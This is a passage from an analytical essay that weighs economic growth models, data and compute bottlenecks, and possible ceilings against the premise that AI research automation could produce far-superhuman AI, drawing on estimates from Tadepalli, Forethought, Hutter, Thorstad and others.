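where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, this is the nine-tenths arithmetic again. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, all the people move to the last tenth, and effort rises at most tenfold. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which allows much more.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest increase in research effort if σ is 0 | Largest increase if σ is 0.61 |
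|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

Only unlimited AI labour would reach these ceilings, and they rise only if AI learns new tasks. If AI learns them too slowly, the growing difficulty of finding ideas eventually outweighs the gains from learning them.

Now suppose only capability improves. A company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 9,000 more. Its research effort can never exceed that of 10,000 people, even if AI learns nearly every task, because the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. With this limit on its effort, the company's progress also slows as ideas get harder to find.

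A software intelligence explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1
- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

As in the standard model, λ measures how much extra research effort helps. When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) per cent. The efficiency returns are the standard model's r. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the lower of these two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

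The efficiency returns are 1.07, as before, because efficiency on fixed tasks grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Judging by the lengths of 96 METR tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. These figures give capability returns of 3.45. The returns would still be about 1.35 if tasks were perfect complements.

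However, the calculation assumes that only length makes a task hard to automate. Choosing which problem to work on might take an afternoon, and a model that can program for a week may still choose badly. If such choices make up 2 per cent of research, longer time horizons won't automate that 2 per cent, and the ceiling will stop rising.

Both conditions held in the 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations that produced an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges of input values, which Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. That evidence is too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability. The finding that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80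 per cent of the simulations is more robust. If one of the two conditions fails, it is more likely to be the efficiency condition.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raised. It also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts that only as higher efficiency.

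The last omission matters most for the expansion premise. Capability in this model is a share of the tasks people can do, so it can't go above 100 per cent. An explosion in Tadepalli's sense could consist entirely of AI researchers at about human level becoming cheaper and more numerous.

### Data, and work that nobody can quickly check

AI systems learn from huge amounts of text and from examples of people doing tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

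One way around this is for a model to attempt problems, have a program check its answers, and learn from the results. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training. Much AI research suits this method, since a program can measure whether a change makes training faster. But no rules determine whether a company has chosen the right strategy, as the rules of chess determine who has won, and nobody can quickly find out whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

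Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. About 20,000 people working for a year would produce a million examples of a week's work. That is feasible for accountancy but not for running a central bank. A million copies of an AI system could produce the same number in a week, but only if employers let them do the job before they were good at it.

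Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating, partly because AI could learn more from each example. Transformer reports that Forethought's Tom Davidson expects this to happen quickly, because people show that it is possible. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that most past improvements in algorithms had the same effect as extra data. These are good reasons to think that AI could learn ordinary jobs from far fewer examples than it uses now. They are less helpful where no examples exist, as with many new scientific questions.

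### Better at AI research but not at other work

Since AI learns fastest when a computer can check its answers, it will probably improve some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computation, making the improvable one a thousand times as efficient slightly less than doubles the system's efficiency. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. An algorithm that already has half the best possible efficiency, for example, can at most double it.

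Progress could therefore come in what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts", which end when the improved part no longer matters much. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model. A few months of acceleration would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

Even a lasting acceleration could be confined to the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms. Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves them. Suppose the growth exponent p is 1.3, so efficiency accelerates. If the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities weakens by 0.5 per cent with every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the exponent for broad capabilities is p minus 0.5, or 0.8. Because this is below 1, their growth rate falls even as efficiency continues to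 accelerate.

The same AI system could also speed up some fields much more than others. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that its effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Patel is more optimistic about broad capabilities and expects automated AI research to produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson also doubts that an explosion would stop because AI excelled in the lab but not in the real world. Patel bases the 2030 forecast partly on AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers. But someone who expects a narrow explosion would predict the same progress, so it doesn't show which view is right. Rapid improvement on tasks where feedback is slow or disputed would be much better evidence for Patel's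 view.

### Automating tasks faster than they become bottlenecks

Most of the models so far hold hardware fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better software could help chip designers, and better chips could help software researchers. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

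In their simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Since real rounds of improvement have a minimum length, the more useful finding is that explosive growth in this model requires so little automation outside software.

The nine-tenths arithmetic helps explain why fast enough automation can offset bottlenecks in the model Davidson and colleagues use. If people's share of the work starts at a tenth and halves every year, the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 times to 20, then 40, then 80. Research effort can therefore keep growing exponentially even though there is always a bottleneck. But if AI never learns to do the last 1 per cent, the limit never rises above 100 times.

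Cunningham and colleagues point out that feedback through the wider economy is also likely to be slower than feedback through software. A faster version of the economic feedback already operates inside AI companies, which use their growing revenue to buy more chips.

### Would greater intelligence remove the bottlenecks?

The expansion premise starts from AI+, so some of these bottlenecks may already be gone by the time it applies. A machine more intelligent than any human could presumably do nearly all the research tasks that people do. People might still keep certain decisions for themselves, perhaps for safety, but Chalmers would count a refusal to let AI use its abilities as a defeater.

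A shortage of chips is also less of a threat to the premise than to a software intelligence explosion, because the premise allows decades. It doesn't require mining, factory construction and power generation to become thousands of times more efficient overnight, which Thorstad rightly says is impossible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, research effort could grow just as fast even if researchers and computing power were perfect complements. But chips would still be a bottleneck if only frontier-sized experiments count, because when companies use their new chips to train ever larger models, the number of such experiments they can run doesn't rise.

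Greater intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Suppose one idea in twenty works and each takes one experiment to test. A researcher with perfect judgement would test only the ideas that work and use a twentieth of the computing power. But this reduction happens only once, because even a more intelligent researcher would still need one experiment to confirm each success.

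Better extrapolation could save more. If experiments at a thousandth of the usual size gave equally reliable results, a company could run a thousand times as many. This saving also has a limit, because AI models below some size are too small to be informative. The best hope for removing the bottleneck altogether is that more intelligent researchers would have better ideas, so that each confirmed idea would bring a larger gain. None of the models in this section measures how the quality of ideas changes above the human level, so they can't show whether this would happen.

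Shortages of data and checkable answers could become more serious as AI improves. People learn difficult jobs from a few years of experience, often without anyone to tell them the right answer, so neither shortage makes human-level performance impossible. There is no such precedent for AI++, which would be well above human level and have no one better to learn from. It could still check its own proofs in mathematics, but in medicine or politics it might have to wait as long as anyone else to find out whether it was right.

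## Estimating how far growth can run

A ceiling would end growth rather than just slow it, as a bottleneck does. The expansion premise is about how far AI improves as well as how fast, so a low enough ceiling would make it false, however quickly AI reached it. In the standard growth model, ideas getting harder to find can slow progress forever but never stop it, which Ord attributes to the equation's simple form. The model therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling, and evidence for or against one has to come from elsewhere.

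### The size of the gap

Chalmers sets the target for AI++ by comparing people with mice. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, also mentions mice and cockroaches but leaves open how far below us they are. Its working target is 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Thorstad cites both targets as examples of the same ambition.

The two targets are less similar than they seem, because Loosemore counts speed as intelligence. One example is an AI scientist that gets from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. This assumes that the whole factor of 1,000 is speed of thought, so that a day contains about 2.7 years of thinking. On Chalmers's definitions, that scientist is no more intelligent than before, so AI could fully meet the second target without any AI++.

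Most of Loosemore's case for room above the human level is also about speed. Neurons exchange signals roughly once a millisecond, and electronic parts could plausibly do it a thousand times faster. The speed of light sets a limit, but it would be an odd coincidence if biology had already reached it. This is a good argument that faster minds are possible. According to the article, though, "depth of thought" is harder to improve and may have fundamental limits that nobody understands. For instance, if working memory needed a link between every pair of items, expanding it from 10 items to 1,000 would raise the number of links from 45 to almost 500,000, an increase of about 11,000 times.

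### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six places where growth might level off. The last column of the table asks which of them threaten the premise.

| Ceiling | What it means | Could it stop growth short of AI++? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and can't predict chaotic systems | Only if people are already fairly close to perfect |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best mind that the available matter and energy can support | Probably not, since today's computers are far from the physical limits |
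| The hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Only if AI can't move to other hardware and better software can't make up for it |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network | Yes, unless AI finds another type |
| The training data | Knowledge that nobody has written down or can put into words | Yes, for the skills that need it |
| The starting system | Flaws that keep the first AI from finding the next improvement | Yes |

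Hutter examines the first of these most closely. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He measures it by averaging a system's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Every system scores between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest score, so intelligence has an upper limit on this scale.

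Two games show what such a limit could be like. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy to learn, so a superintelligence would be impossible in a world where that game was the only activity. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but calculating it takes an impractical amount of computing power, so players can keep getting closer without reaching it. The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter thinks it may or may not have a limit of this kind.

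Whether the premise holds depends on where people are on the scale. A hundredfold increase fits only if the cleverest human scores 0.01 or less. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it out. If they were, the best machines would differ from each other only in speed and in the information they had, and people could record the machines' activity, play it back slowly and follow it. A mouse couldn't follow human science at any speed. So if experts can understand an AI's best work given enough time, that AI probably isn't AI++.

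Chalmers replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just at the limit. This is persuasive for the first two rows of the table but irrelevant to the other four. We can't infer from evolution's record whether neural networks trained on human writing will stop improving at three times the human level. Ord adds that a system could become too large and complicated to improve further without being close to optimal in any respect, and that different intelligence explosions might stop at different levels.

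Even so, one system that stopped improving wouldn't refute the premise. The premise allows decades for the step to far-superhuman AI, and a group of AI+ systems could use that time to look for a different kind of algorithm. The premise would fail only if every approach they tried had a low ceiling.

### Energy, money and atoms

Physical limits have already begun to constrain chip-making. Thorstad notes that packing in more transistors makes a chip harder to power without overheating, that new factories cost billions, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Even if engineers could make transistors one atom wide, they would fit only about 100 times as many into the same area, or fewer than seven further doublings. Thorstad expects every route to better AI to meet similar obstacles, and growth to slow while researchers look for ways around them.

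This is strong evidence that one route is nearly used up, but much weaker evidence that AI will stop short of AI++, because companies can also build more chips, stack them in layers or write better software. Hutter notes that computers are so far from the ultimate physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would change the world beyond recognition, even though growth would still end. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. None of the three gives an estimate of how much energy or computing power AI++ would need, so the disagreement is rather abstract.

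### How much better software could get

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate one limit on growth in an August 2025 paper from Forethought. They start from AI that can replace all the researchers at a company, hold computing power fixed, and ask how much more efficient training could become before software can't improve any further.

The paper first compares that AI with a person. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person learns with about 10^24 operations. The paper assumes that training the AI takes 10^28. People would then be 10,000 times as efficient at learning as the AI, though the paper allows for anything from 100 to a million times.

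Next they list reasons why human learning is itself far from ideal.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
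| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| AI systems sharing information directly | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains together gives a total gain of 7,000 to 90 trillion times. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 billion because it looked extreme and some gains may overlap. Adding the first comparison gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress, which puts the limit 6 to 16 years of progress away.

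The list gives some support to the reply about evolution, since a brain has to work with slow signals and finish learning within a lifetime. The numbers are less well supported. In a discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson explained that he had asked various people to guess the size of the gains, and he accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range. According to the paper, the largest gain on record is about a hundredfold, over three years, in training a model as good as GPT-2. Even the low estimate of the limit is 10,000 times larger than that.

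Several of the gains are reductions in the computing power needed to train a human-level mind, but Forethought treats the total as room to make AI more capable with the same computing power. The two are equivalent only if extra effective compute keeps adding as much ability above the human level as it did below.

Davidson and Houlden estimated how large an intelligence explosion might be by running many simulations with randomly chosen values for the distance to the limit, the returns to research and the other inputs.

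| Progress, at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

About half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. In the simulations, all progress comes from software, so fitting three years of AI progress into one year requires six years' worth of software progress. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Thirty years of progress in one year would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a completely new approach to AI.

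The limit affects these results long before software reaches it, because in the model the returns to research (r) fall steadily to zero at that point. With the central values, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. Returns drop below one after a sixth of that distance, and progress slows over the remaining nine orders of magnitude. Forethought acknowledges that returns might instead stay high almost until the limit, or collapse much sooner.

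### Would such gains amount to AI++?

Roughly three years of progress separate GPT-2 from GPT-3.5. A similar jump starting from systems that match expert researchers would be remarkable, but the mouse comparison would require a larger one.

A footnote in the Forethought paper allows a rough conversion from effective compute to rank within a profession. It uses a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six orders of magnitude of effective compute improve a worker's rank 100-million-fold. Davidson and Houlden take the median technical employee of a leading AI company to be about the thousandth best in the world, so one step, from the median to the best, is a thousandfold improvement in rank. Their starting AI is as good as the average employee and needs a hundredfold improvement, or two thirds of a step on a logarithmic scale, to match the best person.

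If AI++ means 100 times the intelligence of the best person, we can work out how much each step would have to be worth.

| Total gain (orders of magnitude) | Steps above the best person | How many times as intelligent as the median researcher the best one must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| 6 (low estimate of the limit) | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 11 (middle estimate) | 4.2 | 3 |
| 16 (high estimate) | 6.4 | 2 |

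The three-year explosion that the paper considers probable falls far short of the strongest claims. It would support them only if the best AI researcher were a thousand times as intelligent as a typical colleague, which nobody believes. Even if software reached the high estimate, the best researcher would have to be twice as intelligent as the median one, and every later step would have to add as much. That isn't absurd, but the median researcher can read the best one's papers, while a mouse can't read at all, so four or six steps of that size look smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

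The conversion is fragile because rank means little beyond the best person alive and Greenblatt's figure is a guess. The conversion also leaves out hardware. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, ten years would add another five orders of magnitude of computing power, and the premise allows more than ten years. So software gains probably don't reach AI++ on fixed hardware, but they might if hardware grows too.

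Gains that fall short of AI++ could still be enormous. Greenblatt guesses that a gain of six orders of magnitude could turn 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million that are more capable and work at 120 times human speed.

### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the ceiling

The 1960 projection that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 shows the danger of estimating the limit of growth from the growth curve. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Yet the projection was accurate for some time. A hyperbola that reaches infinity on that date and passes through the 1900 population of 1.6 billion gives 3.9 billion for 1975, within 3 per cent of the actual figure of 4 billion that Thorstad reports. For 2020 it gives about 30 billion, almost four times the actual population.

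Population growth slowed because birth rates fell, long before the world ran out of space, and for reasons that couldn't be found in two thousand years of population figures. AI progress could likewise stop well below any limit predicted from physics or computer science.

A worked example shows how little early data can reveal. Let A be AI's intelligence, with the best human at 1, and suppose it grows according to

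dA/dt = kA^1.5 × (1 − A/ceiling)

The first part is the standard model with a growth exponent of 1.5. The bracket is a damping term of the kind Ord describes, which has little effect at first and stops growth at the ceiling. The ceiling is 20 in one case, well short of a hundredfold increase, and 2,000 in the other. The constant k is set so that A doubles in the first year in both cases, as researchers would set it if they fitted each curve to the same data.

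| Month | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 13.9 |
| 36 | 13.8 | 65 |
| 42 | 17.7 | About 1,900 |

After eighteen months AI is three times as intelligent as the best human, and the two curves differ by 3 per cent, which is too little for any existing measure of intelligence to detect. The relative growth rate doesn't distinguish them either, because on the lower curve it keeps rising until month 27. Someone who watched the lower curve for two years would see faster-than-exponential growth throughout and might reasonably expect AI++ within another year or so, but that curve never reaches AI++.

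Ord recommends tracking how the returns change as well as how large they are, and in this example that gives the earliest warning. The measured growth exponent stays at about 1.5 if the ceiling is 2,000, but if the ceiling is 20, it starts at 1.45 and falls to 1.39 after one year and 1.16 after two. But published estimates of the returns to research range from below 0.5 to above 3, so a drop of 0.06 in the first year would be too small to detect. By the time the fall was clear, AI would already be a quarter of the way to its ceiling.
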